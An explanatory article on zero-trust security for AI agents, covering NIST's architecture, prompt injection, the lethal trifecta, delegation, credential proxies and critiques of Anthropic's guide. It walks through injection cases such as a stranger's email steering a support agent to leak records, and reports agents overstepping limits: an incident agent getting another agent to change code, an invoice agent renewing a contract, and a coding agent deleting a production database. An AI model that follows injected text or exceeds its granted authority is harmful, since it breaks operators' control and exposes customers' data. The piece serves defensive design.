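# Runtime AI Governance and Zero-Trust Security: Prompt Firewalls, Egress Controls and Policy Enforcement at Execution

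## What are zero trust and runtime AI governance?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks every request for access and doesn't trust a request more because it comes from the company's own network. Runtime AI governance is a newer and looser term for applying an organisation's rules to an AI system while it runs, using checks that can block its actions. Since 2025 security teams have been combining the two, mainly because of agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. An agent may be able to read a mailbox, query a customer database and run code, often with nobody watching, so the organisation needs a way to decide which of the agent's requests to allow.

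### What zero trust replaced

In the 1990s, organisations mostly secured their computers by securing the edge of their network. A firewall on that boundary let some kinds of traffic through and blocked the rest, and the machines behind it could communicate fairly freely. Organisations relied on a single guarded gateway because setting up thousands of dissimilar machines securely was beyond most administrators. It was already known that an attacker who got past the gateway would meet little resistance inside. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces the standard image for this weakness to Bill Cheswick, who had set up such a gateway at AT&T and in 1990 described the result as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre".

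Companies then weakened the network perimeter themselves. Oil firms needed data from the contractors who surveyed their fields, staff worked from other companies' offices, and each arrangement required another exception at the perimeter. Paul Simmonds, a former security chief at AstraZeneca, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the drug maker had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 firewall rules. Nobody had documented the rules, and Simmonds did not know what they were for.

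Simmonds and security chiefs from Royal Mail, BP and other large firms then formed the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell. Spencer and Pizio date it to 2003, though it formally launched in January 2004. Its members argued for "de-perimeterisation", which in practice meant shrinking the guarded boundary until it fitted around a single asset. They used their purchasing budgets to press vendors for the products this required. The Forum disbanded on 1 November 2013. Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for The Open Group, the consortium that hosted it, declared its work complete.

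John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had started calling this idea zero trust in 2009, according to Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust*, and he published the founding report a year later. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) asked security teams to secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, give people the least privilege their job needs and enforce that strictly, and inspect and log all traffic. The report's main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to the American credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords, so a boundary device could not stop him from taking credit reports, which he sold to a crime ring. He left the company in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed kept downloading reports until 2002, and the thieves took about 30,000 identities.

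Kindervag's account of the past was a little unfair because it presented the chewy centre as something the profession had wanted, when Cheswick had meant it as a warning. Spencer and Pizio also argue that the name "zero trust" succeeded where "de-perimeterisation" had not because it gave vendors a way to sell what their customers were asking for.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined zero trust in Special Publication 800-207, published in August 2020. In May 2021 an executive order gave US federal agency heads 60 days to plan a move to zero trust. The NIST document is still the common reference, and most writing about zero trust for AI uses its vocabulary.

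### How a request travels through NIST's model

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines a subject as a person, application or other non-human entity that requests access, and a resource as what it requests access to, such as a database, printer or computing service. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point on the path between subject and resource lets it through or stops it. The decision point has two parts, a policy engine that makes the decision and a policy administrator that carries it out.

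Take an employee with a company laptop who wants to open the human resources database.

1. Software on the laptop picks up the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which hands it to the policy engine.
2. The engine weighs what it knows: who is asking, whether the laptop has its security patches, what the database's owners require (a second login factor, say), and any current reports of attacks. It approves or refuses, and logs the decision.
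3. On approval, the administrator issues a credential for this one session and configures the enforcement point, here a gateway directly in front of the database, to open a connection.
4. The employee works over that encrypted connection. The gateway closes it when the work is finished, when the session times out, or when the administrator withdraws the approval.

The messages in steps 1 to 3 belong to the control plane, and the employee's work in step 4 belongs to the data plane. NIST wants the two logically separate, so that ordinary machines on the network cannot directly reach the components that make access decisions.

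The organisation chooses how the engine decides. The engine can require a request to meet a fixed list of criteria, or it can calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. It can also judge each request alone or consider the subject's recent activity. Rose and colleagues prefer considering recent activity where the infrastructure allows it. They give the example of a human resources clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is legitimate on its own, so only an engine that keeps a history can flag the change.

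The implicit trust zone is the area beyond the enforcement point. NIST compares it to an airport boarding area, where passengers, crew and staff mingle and are all trusted because they passed the same security checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot control what happens past it. An old corporate network was like one very large boarding area. Zero trust moves the check closer to the resource to make the trusted area as small as possible, like screening people at the door of each aircraft.

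Rose and colleagues sum up zero trust in seven tenets, which roughly describe how an organisation should work. It treats every data source and computing service as a resource, and monitors the state of every device, since an unpatched laptop may deserve less access than a patched one. It secures all communication, inside the building as well as outside. It grants access one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs, and permission for one system never gives access to another. It bases each decision on current facts such as identity, device, time and recent behaviour, and decides before access begins and again when those facts change. It also records what happens and uses the records to write better rules.

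Rose and colleagues admit that the tenets are ideals, and they expected most organisations to combine the old perimeter with the new checks. There is also no single product to buy. NIST's cybersecurity centre later worked with 24 vendors and ended up with 19 different example builds, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST's Latest Guidance Bolsters Identity Management*. The model has a limit that matters a good deal for AI. Someone who steals a human resources employee's credentials and laptop can still open the employee database, because that account has permission. Zero trust limits the damage to what the account can reach. In the 2020 document, Rose and colleagues also warn briefly that an attacker might trick a software agent that manages security systems into doing a task on the attacker's behalf.

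### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A chatbot only returns that answer. In an agent, the output can also be a request to use a tool, which is a function such as "search the mailbox" or "run this script". The model only produces text, and the program around it reads the request, runs the tool and feeds the result back. This leaves room for a check before the tool runs.

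In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives a goal, reasons over its context (all the text in the model's input), selects a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. For example, an agent that answers a shop's customer emails might read a message, call one tool to look up the order, read the result, and call another to send a reply.

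Three features of this loop concern security engineers. Tool output goes into the context, so the contents of an email or a database field can influence the agent's next action. The agent chooses its tools and arguments as it runs, so nobody can review the calls in advance as they would review ordinary code. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, so a planted instruction can persist after the conversation that introduced it.

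Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools on outside servers. An MCP server describes its tools in ordinary language, and the model reads these descriptions to decide when and how to use each tool. A malicious server can therefore put an attack in a description. Organisations now often route tool calls through an agent gateway, a proxy that authenticates, authorises and logs each call.

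This attack is called prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect when the text is in content the model reads. Indirect injection worries operators of agents most because the attacker needs no account or access. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the document telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. Anyone who can email the shop's email agent can try the same trick.

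David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece because experienced security people kept mistaking prompt injection for SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and a careless application runs them. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data. A language model has no such separation, because the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and the text of a web page all reach it as a single sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

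Developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or by marking outside content so that the model is less likely to act on it. David C doubts that such measures will ever prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, because the underlying technology does not separate instructions from data. A closer comparison, on this view, is the "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can trick it into using. If the model can always be tricked, it makes sense to limit what it can do, using deterministic software outside the model. Podala Narasimha goes further and designs every control on the assumption that the attacker already directs the agent, but the paper reports no measurements of how well the resulting system withstands attacks.

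### Where the software runs

Much of this software runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads programs over a group of machines called a cluster. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and isolated from other containers, although containers on the same machine normally share the core of its operating system. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, each made up of one container or a few that belong together. A machine that hosts pods is called a node. A namespace is a named section of the cluster to which administrators can attach separate permissions and limits. Changes to the cluster go through the API server, which accepts or rejects each request. Programs identify themselves to it with a service account, an identity for software rather than for a person. The shop's email agent might be one pod in a customer support namespace, with its own service account.

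In a walk-through for operators, CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project, describes a model server in one pod with a chat page in front of it. The pods are healthy, the logs are clean, and users are getting answers. Kubernetes has done its job of scheduling and isolating the workload, but it cannot determine whether a prompt should be allowed, whether a reply contains a password, or whether the model should have a particular tool. CNCF recommends a separate policy layer in front of the model, which it compares to the authentication and input checks that any web service needs on top of its hosting.

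### What runtime AI governance means

Such a policy layer is most of what people mean by runtime AI governance. *The 7Cs of Runtime AI Governance* (Nwaiwu, Immánuel and Goswami) defines it as watching AI systems and enforcing policies on them in real time, "while they're actively in use", and contrasts it with relying on checks before deployment. The glossary entry in NHIMG's *Runtime AI Governance* places it between the policies an organisation sets at deployment and its response after an incident.

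The phrase "runtime AI governance" comes mostly from vendors. Immánuel and Goswami work for Traefik Labs, and the second half of their e-book is about the company's gateway. Aligne AI's *Runtime Governance for GenAI* (2026) is a sales document which argues that writing rules down does not enforce them, and WitnessAI's *Executive guide to zero-trust AI governance* (2026) combines the two fashionable terms. Gartner uses its own term, AI trust, risk and security management, and its *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* treats runtime enforcement as one part of that. Zero trust got its name in a similar way. The commercial origin does not make the underlying idea wrong, but the term's scope varies with what each vendor's product covers.

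Researchers have begun to use the phrase more exactly. It appears in the title of *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), and Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), all three of them at a company named Kyvvu, turn it into a formula. For them a policy is a deterministic function of four things, which one can write as

*p* = *f*(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation),

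where *p* is the probability that the action would break a rule. "Deterministic" means that the same four inputs always give the same *p*. The second input is what separates this from an ordinary permission. For the shop's agent, sending an email to an outside address is harmless after it has read the returns policy. After it has read a thousand customer records, the same email is a likely data breach, and a rule that looks only at the action cannot tell the two apart.

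Public bodies have reached similar conclusions, starting from zero trust. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) applies zero-trust principles to agents. On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten tenets for managing agents' identities. One is that what an agent is allowed to do should stay separate from what it decides to try, since proving who an agent is does not show that its next action is safe. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* also explains that, under an executive order of September 2026, NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. Its recent papers on "SI agents" therefore concern the same ordinary agents.

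The same four controls recur under all these labels. The clearest list of them is in guidance for companies using or developing AI agents, written by specialists from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises the guidance.

Prompt filtering comes first on the path. A prompt firewall inspects text entering or leaving a model and can block, alter or flag it. For the shop, it would scan incoming emails for text that looks like an instruction to the agent, and outgoing replies for card numbers. Egress control limits which outside destinations the software may connect to. The agent might be able to reach only the company that hosts its model and the shop's mail server, so that stolen records can't be sent anywhere else. Action authorisation uses a policy engine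 to check every tool call before it runs. The engine might let the agent refund £20 on its own but require a person to approve a refund of £2,000. Behavioural monitoring compares what the agent does with a record of its normal activity, and would alert a person if an agent that usually opens thirty orders an hour opened three thousand.

NIST's terms fit some of these four controls better than others. Egress control and the authorisation of actions are enforcement points in the full sense, because each receives a definite request and applies a rule to allow or block it. If every request must pass through them and nobody can tamper with them, they approach what computer scientists call a reference monitor. Monitoring resembles a NIST policy engine that keeps a history of requests, as in the example of the clerk opening a hundred records, although in many systems it only raises an alert and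 leaves someone else to stop the activity. The prompt firewall fits least well because it isn't responding to a request for access. It has to estimate from wording alone whether a piece of text is an attack, and it is sometimes wrong.

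## What changes when the one asking for access is an AI agent?

NIST's zero-trust model checks who is asking for access and whether that person or program may have it. Rose and colleagues accepted that a thief with an employee's laptop and credentials would pass. With an agent, the attacker doesn't have to steal anything. If the agent reads hostile text and follows it, the attacker is directing a program that has logged in properly and has permission for every request it makes.

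*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an agent that an attacker has taken over but that still has a valid identity and stays within its permissions. Authentication only keeps out programs without a valid identity, and authorisation only confines a program to its permissions, so neither stops a hijacked agent. Those permissions can also be much wider than the agent's task. The paper studies supercomputing clusters, where many research groups share machines and storage. File access on these clusters is usually granted by user rather than by project, so if a researcher works on three projects and starts an agent for one, the agent can access the files of all three. Anyone who can write to a shared folder in the first project can plant text there that directs the agent into the other two.

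### Two permitted requests and one leak

Suppose the shop's email agent is allowed to read customer records so it can look up orders, and to send email so it can reply to people.

1. A stranger writes to the support address. The message looks like a question about a late parcel, but part of it is aimed at the model and asks for other customers' details to go to an outside address.
2. The agent reads the message, as its job requires, and the text joins the shop's own instructions in the context. On some attempts the model follows it.
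3. The agent asks for the customer records. The enforcement point confirms that this is the support agent and that the support agent may read customer records, and lets the request through.
4. The agent asks to send an email. The enforcement point confirms that the support agent may send email, and lets that through too.

The records have now left the company, and both checks gave the correct answer. Better authentication wouldn't help, because a second login factor or a fresher certificate would only confirm the support agent's identity again. The log shows a lookup followed by an email, just as it does when the agent answers a real question. A request for thousands of records might stand out, but a request for one well-chosen customer would not. A rule based on the agent's actions so far, as Kaptein and colleagues propose, could refuse the email, though it would need some way to tell this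 reply from a legitimate one.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Having a person approve each outgoing message limits what the agent sends, but by then it has already read the records and may have another permitted way to get them out. OpenAI therefore advises restricting both the data an agent can read and where it can send it.

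### The confused deputy

The shop's agent is a confused deputy in David C's sense, a problem older than AI. Suppose a shared compiler is allowed to write to the company's billing file to record usage, and also writes its debugging output to any file the user names. A user with no right to touch the billing file can name it as the output file, and the compiler will overwrite it. The file system allows this because it checks only the compiler's permission.

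The usual fix is for the deputy to use the requester's permissions for anything the requester supplied. The compiler would open the output file with the user's rights and the billing file with its own. This is hard to do with an agent because the model doesn't separate the shop's instructions from the stranger's email. The database receives a request from the support agent whichever text prompted the lookup.

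The repair does work where ordinary code can decide beforehand what the agent may access. If the shop's software verifies which customer is writing and opens only that customer's account for the conversation, the agent can't read anyone else's orders, whatever the email contains. An agent that summarises the week's complaints is a harder case, because it needs many customers' records and has to read what strangers wrote.

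An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, every component permits the payment, even though nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract.

### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

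*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a quick way to spot designs like the shop's. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, collect the data and send it away. Removing any one of them stops this attack, because the attacker then has no way to reach the agent, no private data to take or no channel for getting it out.

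Willison lists 17 products in which people had reported this kind of theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's official MCP server. Most of the reports are researchers' demonstrations, so the list is evidence that the flaw was common, but not that criminals often used it. The vendors fixed almost all of the cases promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out, but the model remained as easy to manipulate as before.

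That route can be hard to notice. Data can leave when an image loads from an outside address or when the user clicks a link. Users also create the combination themselves when they connect MCP tools from different suppliers, none of whom can see the full set. GitHub's MCP server provided the combination by itself because it could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

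Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't restart with an empty context, a person has to supervise the agent, or the operator needs some other reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes deleting files and making payments, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

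Meta uses an email assistant as an example and gives three ways it could comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders. It could run without real private data, such as in a test environment. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A shop can't use the first option, because its customers are strangers, or the second, because the assistant needs real data to look up orders. That leaves the third, and because customers aren't trusted recipients either, a person has to check the drafts.

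An agent can sometimes switch between combinations partway through a job. It might browse the web without access to private data, then move to internal systems after its operator has disabled outside communication for the rest of the session. Any hostile text from the web is still in the context, but it can't make the agent send anything out.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe", even though an agent with no private data can still do damage after reading hostile text. An exception for that pair would make the rule less simple. Meta itself warns that following the rule doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

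Memory is another difficulty because the rule counts properties per session. An agent that keeps notes could read a hostile page on Monday, save the planted instruction, and open the customer database on Tuesday while it has permission to send email. Neither session would count as having all three properties unless the designers treated the agent's notes as untrusted input.

### What identity controls still do

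Identity controls determine how much a hijacked agent can reach and help investigators work out afterwards which agent did what, but they can't detect the hijacking itself. Many deployments lack even these controls. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents on the company's version of Kubernetes that log in with a fixed identifier and secret, and receive access tokens that carry no information about the user. The tools they call sometimes rely on shared tokens with broad access. Such a tool can't check whether the person behind a request was entitled to make it.

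Each agent should have its own identity. If the shop's support agent and its reporting agent share an account, each has the other's permissions, and the log can't show which one acted. A workload identity belongs to one running program. Palo Alto Networks' *Secrets, Out* recommends SPIFFE, an open standard for issuing these identities. A service on the platform checks facts about the program, such as which Kubernetes service account it runs under, then issues it a signed identity document, so the program needs no stored password to get one. OpenAI also suggests recording the task, the session and the software that makes up the agent, since the same program may work for different people at different times.

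**Short-lived credentials.** A token that expires in ten minutes is much less useful to a thief than a permanent key. Expiry does little to stop a hijacked agent, which can get a new token when the old one runs out. Even with short-lived tokens, responders in an emergency have to both end the agent's task and revoke its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave valid tokens with other services, and that revoking a credential doesn't halt work already in progress.

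An access token can name both a user and the agent acting for them. OAuth, the standard that lets a person authorise one program to use another service without giving away a password, supports this through an extension called token exchange. The agent sends the authorisation server one token that represents the user and another that represents itself. The server returns a new token, typically limited to one service, with the user as its subject and the agent in a separate field as the "actor". If a clerk asks a shop's agent for a refund, the payment service can then require that both the clerk and the agent are allowed to issue refunds. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* argues that the token should also state what the agent may do, so that each service can decide without a separate lookup. OpenAI's version starts from a token for the whole task, which the agent's software exchanges for narrower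 credentials as the task proceeds.

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions partly solves the confused deputy problem, because an agent working for a junior clerk can't open the payroll. It offers less protection when the user is the finance director, and none when a stranger's email starts the job, because then there is no user whose permissions apply.

Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is wary of delegated identity altogether. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) describes two arrangements at Anthropic. Some agents have a service account with a single job and no human identity attached. Others run under the credentials of an employee at a keyboard, who answers for the result. Clinton thinks accountability becomes unclear between these two cases, when an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person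 isn't watching. A token that names both the person and the agent improves the record but doesn't settle who is accountable.

**Credential proxies.** In a typical deployment, according to *From Zero Trust to Zero Custody*, the key for the model provider is in an environment variable and the database password is in the connection settings. An agent that can run code can read both, and hostile text can prompt it to reveal them. A credential proxy keeps secrets where the agent can't read them. The agent sends its request without a credential. The proxy checks the request, adds the credential and forwards it, and the agent receives only the answer. Clinton says that remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, run this way. The isolated machine that runs the agent never holds the tokens for the services it uses.

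A proxy makes it very hard to steal the credential through the agent, but the agent can still use it. In the shop's case, the attacker could not take the mail password and use it next month, but could still get the agent to send the email. The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it holds everyone's credentials.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

Anthropic's security team learned by accident how delegation can widen an agent's reach. The team had built an agent to help with production incidents and had given it read-only access to logs and permission to post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 the team moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, before the responsible engineer arrived, the agent located the fault and messaged a second agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix.

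A person reviewed the fix before it reached production, and Clinton counts the episode as a success for the controls. But the first agent got code changed even though the team had given it no way to change code itself. An agent's real permissions include whatever it can get other agents to do, which a review of its own tools won't reveal. Clinton concludes that operators should limit access and actions rather than rely on what they believe a model is currently unable to do.

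Hostile text can travel along the same route. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, consider a chain in which a user asks agent A for something, A delegates part of it to agent B, and B passes a smaller part to agent C, which calls a protected tool. They ask what should happen if an attacker takes over A after the delegation. C's credential and its permission for the tool are still valid, so a check that considers only C will allow the call, even though the request may now serve the attacker.

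They separate the permissions that an agent received, *D*, from those it can use at the moment, *E*(*t*), and require

*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*,

which means that current permissions can shrink but never grow beyond the original grant. If C received permission to read and update support tickets, an alert about A might reduce that to reading, or to nothing, without waiting for C's credential to expire. The effect also runs the other way. If C reads something hostile, the system reconsiders what A and B may do in that workflow and leaves their unrelated work alone. When the necessary security information is missing or stale, it refuses the request.

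All of this depends on something else detecting that A is compromised, which is the hard part. Khan and Syed assume the alert arrives. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, and they have not yet evaluated the approach. They also accept that a general policy engine could apply the same rule if it received the information about A.

Standard OAuth doesn't do this. A token from an exchange can carry a nested list of earlier actors, but under the specification that list is only informational, and services should not use it in access decisions. So C's token may record that A was involved, but the tool still bases its decision on the user and C.

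A simpler precaution is to pass on less access at each step. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* (2026), an essay in the newsletter The Agentic Mesh, proposes a "derived grant" for each delegated agent, which keeps the original purpose and expiry but covers only the subtask. This limits what a compromised agent can pass down, but it doesn't stop two agents from cooperating through a shared resource. Li and colleagues describe one agent that leaves data in a common folder and another that sends it out, where each agent's behaviour looks harmless by itself.

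### Anthropic's guide and its critics

Anthropic's guide *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) collects most of these measures into a programme for companies. It starts from the problem in the shop example, that access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. The guide is also a response to faster attacks, as Anthropic argues that AI has cut the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a working attack from months to hours.

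The guide sorts controls into three tiers. Foundation is the minimum, and is enough by itself only for small teams. Most organisations should aim for Enterprise, and Advanced is for regulated industries and others for whom a breach would be very serious. (Anthropic's announcement calls the upper two tiers Advanced and Optimized.) *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by Pomerium, which sells access proxies, lists the guide's contents, some of which are below.

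| Area | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic IDs, short-lived tokens | Certificates, with both ends of a connection proving identity | Keys held in dedicated hardware |
| Permissions | Fixed roles with default deny | Rules that consider context, temporary extra rights | A fresh decision at every action, access that expires with the task |
| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware protection for data in use |
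| Inputs and outputs | Format and pattern filters | Filters for known attacks and for meaning | Classifiers, human approval of risky actions |

Permanent API keys and shared passwords don't meet even the Foundation tier's requirements. Anthropic also expects the requirements to rise over time, so that today's Advanced tier becomes the Enterprise standard and today's Enterprise tier becomes Foundation.

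Anthropic proposes choosing between controls by asking whether each one makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message just make it tedious. They worked against people, who get bored and have other things to do, but work less well against software that can retry all night for very little money. In the shop, a limit of twenty emails an hour slows the leak, but letting the agent write only to the customer in the current conversation stops it from mailing the records to an outside address.

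Several security writers objected that the guide offers little that is new. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* (2026) calls it a commercial because it has no named authors or references, and says its history of zero trust is wrong. The guide traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then jumps to NIST in 2020, omitting the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. It also gives a single 2027 deadline for all US federal agencies, but no such deadline existed. The same critique rates the security content as competent and holds that zero trust didn't need a rewrite for agents. If so, the guide's use of old methods is not a serious fault, but its errors give readers less reason to trust the parts that are harder to check.

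In *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, Rosenquist is more worried about practicality. The guide takes little account of cost, business disruption or installation time, and Rosenquist expects some controls to be out of date by the time they are in place. Rosenquist also wants independent teams to attack the controls before anyone relies on them for assurance.

A more technical objection applies the guide's test to its own recommendations. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, notes that the short-lived tokens in the Foundation tier are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. SANS describes attackers who steal tokens with malware and fake login pages, and then need neither the password nor the second login factor. *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* (Hardt, 2026) argues that a short lifetime only gives the thief less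 time, which makes the attack tedious.

Hardt would replace the token with a private key that never leaves the agent and signs each request, so a thief would find nothing to reuse. The guide includes hardware-held keys only in its top tier. Hardt designed the IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft standard in which every credential is useless without its signing key, and so has an interest in this approach, but the reasoning holds regardless. Signing keys wouldn't have protected the shop, though, because a hijacked agent would sign the attacker's request with its own valid key.

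Hardt's other complaint, which applies more directly to hijacking, is that the guide's permissions mostly take the form "this agent may use this tool", when a useful permission would, for example, let the agent pay a named recipient up to $3,000, once, before Friday. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* identifies the same gap.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered these critics directly. Clinton's article, published a month after Hardt's, partly answers the objection about tokens, because an agent behind a credential proxy holds no token that could be stolen. The proxy still holds the tokens, so the risk of theft moves to a better-protected machine. Clinton also writes that a security chief's job is to keep risk within known bounds, and that refusing every request drives employees to use agents in secret. This view is closer to Rosenquist's concern for the business than the guide's strict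 test is.

The test may be too strict about friction. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* points out that attackers also pay for their models and can run out of money, although it concedes that Anthropic's claim is "probably true enough" for now. If an attempt costs 10 cents and one in a thousand succeeds, each success costs $100 on average. A filter that blocks 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded raises that to $1,000, which might deter an attacker from going after a small shop's customer list but wouldn't protect a bank. Anthropic's own Advanced tier includes a classifier that screens inputs, which is friction of this kind because it lowers the success rate without bringing it to zero.

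## What separates an enforced control from a written policy?

An enforced control stops a forbidden action whether or not the agent cooperates, while a written policy has an effect only if its reader complies. Much of what organisations call AI policy is text in a staff handbook or an agent's system prompt. Anthropic's test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious only works on a control that runs.

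### Google's refund demonstration

Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, show the difference with a returns agent that they built at Google and published in August. Normally the agent reads a customer's request, writes a short Python script to calculate any restocking deduction, records the refund in a database and sends a receipt. In the attack, a customer whose order cost $149 demands a $10,000 refund and asks the agent to run a script that prints the host machine's environment variables, which often contain secret keys.

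The obvious response is to add a line to the system prompt forbidding refunds above the order total. Saboo and Dong don't accept that line as a security boundary. An injected instruction can override it, a developer can weaken it while editing the prompt for some other reason, and a new model may treat it differently. They put three controls outside the model instead:

- The agent signs each database write with its own key, and the database checks the signature before saving the record.
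- The agent's Python runs in a sandbox built on gVisor, software that stands between a program and the machine's real operating system. The sandbox has no network connection, and scripts stop after five seconds.
- A gateway compares prompts, replies and database updates with fixed rules.

Only the gateway limits the size of the refund, since a hijacked agent can still sign with its own valid key. The signature proves which agent wrote the record and reveals any later change to the figure in the database. The sandbox handles the attacker's other request by letting the script run without access to the host's variables or an outbound connection.

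### What a reference monitor has to do

The usual standard for judging such controls comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) pointed out that existing defences put a barrier around the machine, which did nothing to stop a malicious user who already had legitimate access. A hijacked agent is in much the same position. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must always run, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

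Anderson showed that a Honeywell computer of the time fell short because its hardware, which kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, suspended that check when the operating system did work on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor didn't solve the problem, because the operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

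For the returns agent, "always invoked" means that every way the agent can pay out money passes through a check. If the gateway inspects database updates but the agent also has a tool that calls the card processor directly, the refund limit covers only one of the two routes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the requirement for agents as intercepting every policy-relevant action before it has an external effect, so the designer must first find every channel through which the agent can act.

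"Tamperproof" means that the agent can't change the check, its rules or the records the check uses. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular open-source agents that people run on their own machines, including OpenClaw. In all four, the code that decides which files the agent may open runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who gains control of the text processing could therefore interfere with the file check too.

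A language model fails as a monitor because it is too large to verify. Nobody can analyse its billions of parameters and establish that it will refuse every excessive refund, whereas a person can read a comparison between two numbers in a few seconds.

Saltzer and Schroeder fill in the detail with a list of design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. This restates Anderson's "always invoked" with a warning that if a system saves the result of a check and someone's authority then changes, the saved result is wrong. The problem has returned with agents. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) notes that a guard system called ShieldAgent retrieves past workflows that it recorded as safe, and that such a record may involve an employee who has since left.

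Under least privilege, a zero-trust principle, the returns agent might be allowed to refund only the order under discussion. That limits the damage when another check fails.

The last relevant principle, fail-safe defaults, means granting access only by explicit permission and refusing everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to catch. If someone forgets to permit a legitimate action, a user complains and the company fixes it, whereas if someone forgets to forbid a dangerous one, nothing visibly goes wrong until an attacker finds it. Google's sample gateway violates this principle because it looks for a few forbidden patterns and allows everything else. The sample policy in Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design follows it, refusing calls by default and listing the permitted ones.

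### Five forms of the same rule

A company can express its refund limit in at least five ways, and the later ones are generally harder to defeat.

The limit written in the finance handbook works on staff, who can read it and may lose their jobs for ignoring it. The agent has probably never seen the handbook, so it could exceed the limit even if nobody attacks it. The handbook is still worth having because it records what the company decided, and whoever writes the other forms of the limit needs something to check them against.

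Putting a rule in the system prompt at least shows it to the model. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to make no changes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that agents with only prompt instructions leaked data in all five of its attack trials. In a larger test, *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that adding the policy to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, though the rate ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the model. Violations persisted partly because the models could not see some of the facts the rules referred to. An agent can't keep a refund below the order total, for example, if it can't see the total.

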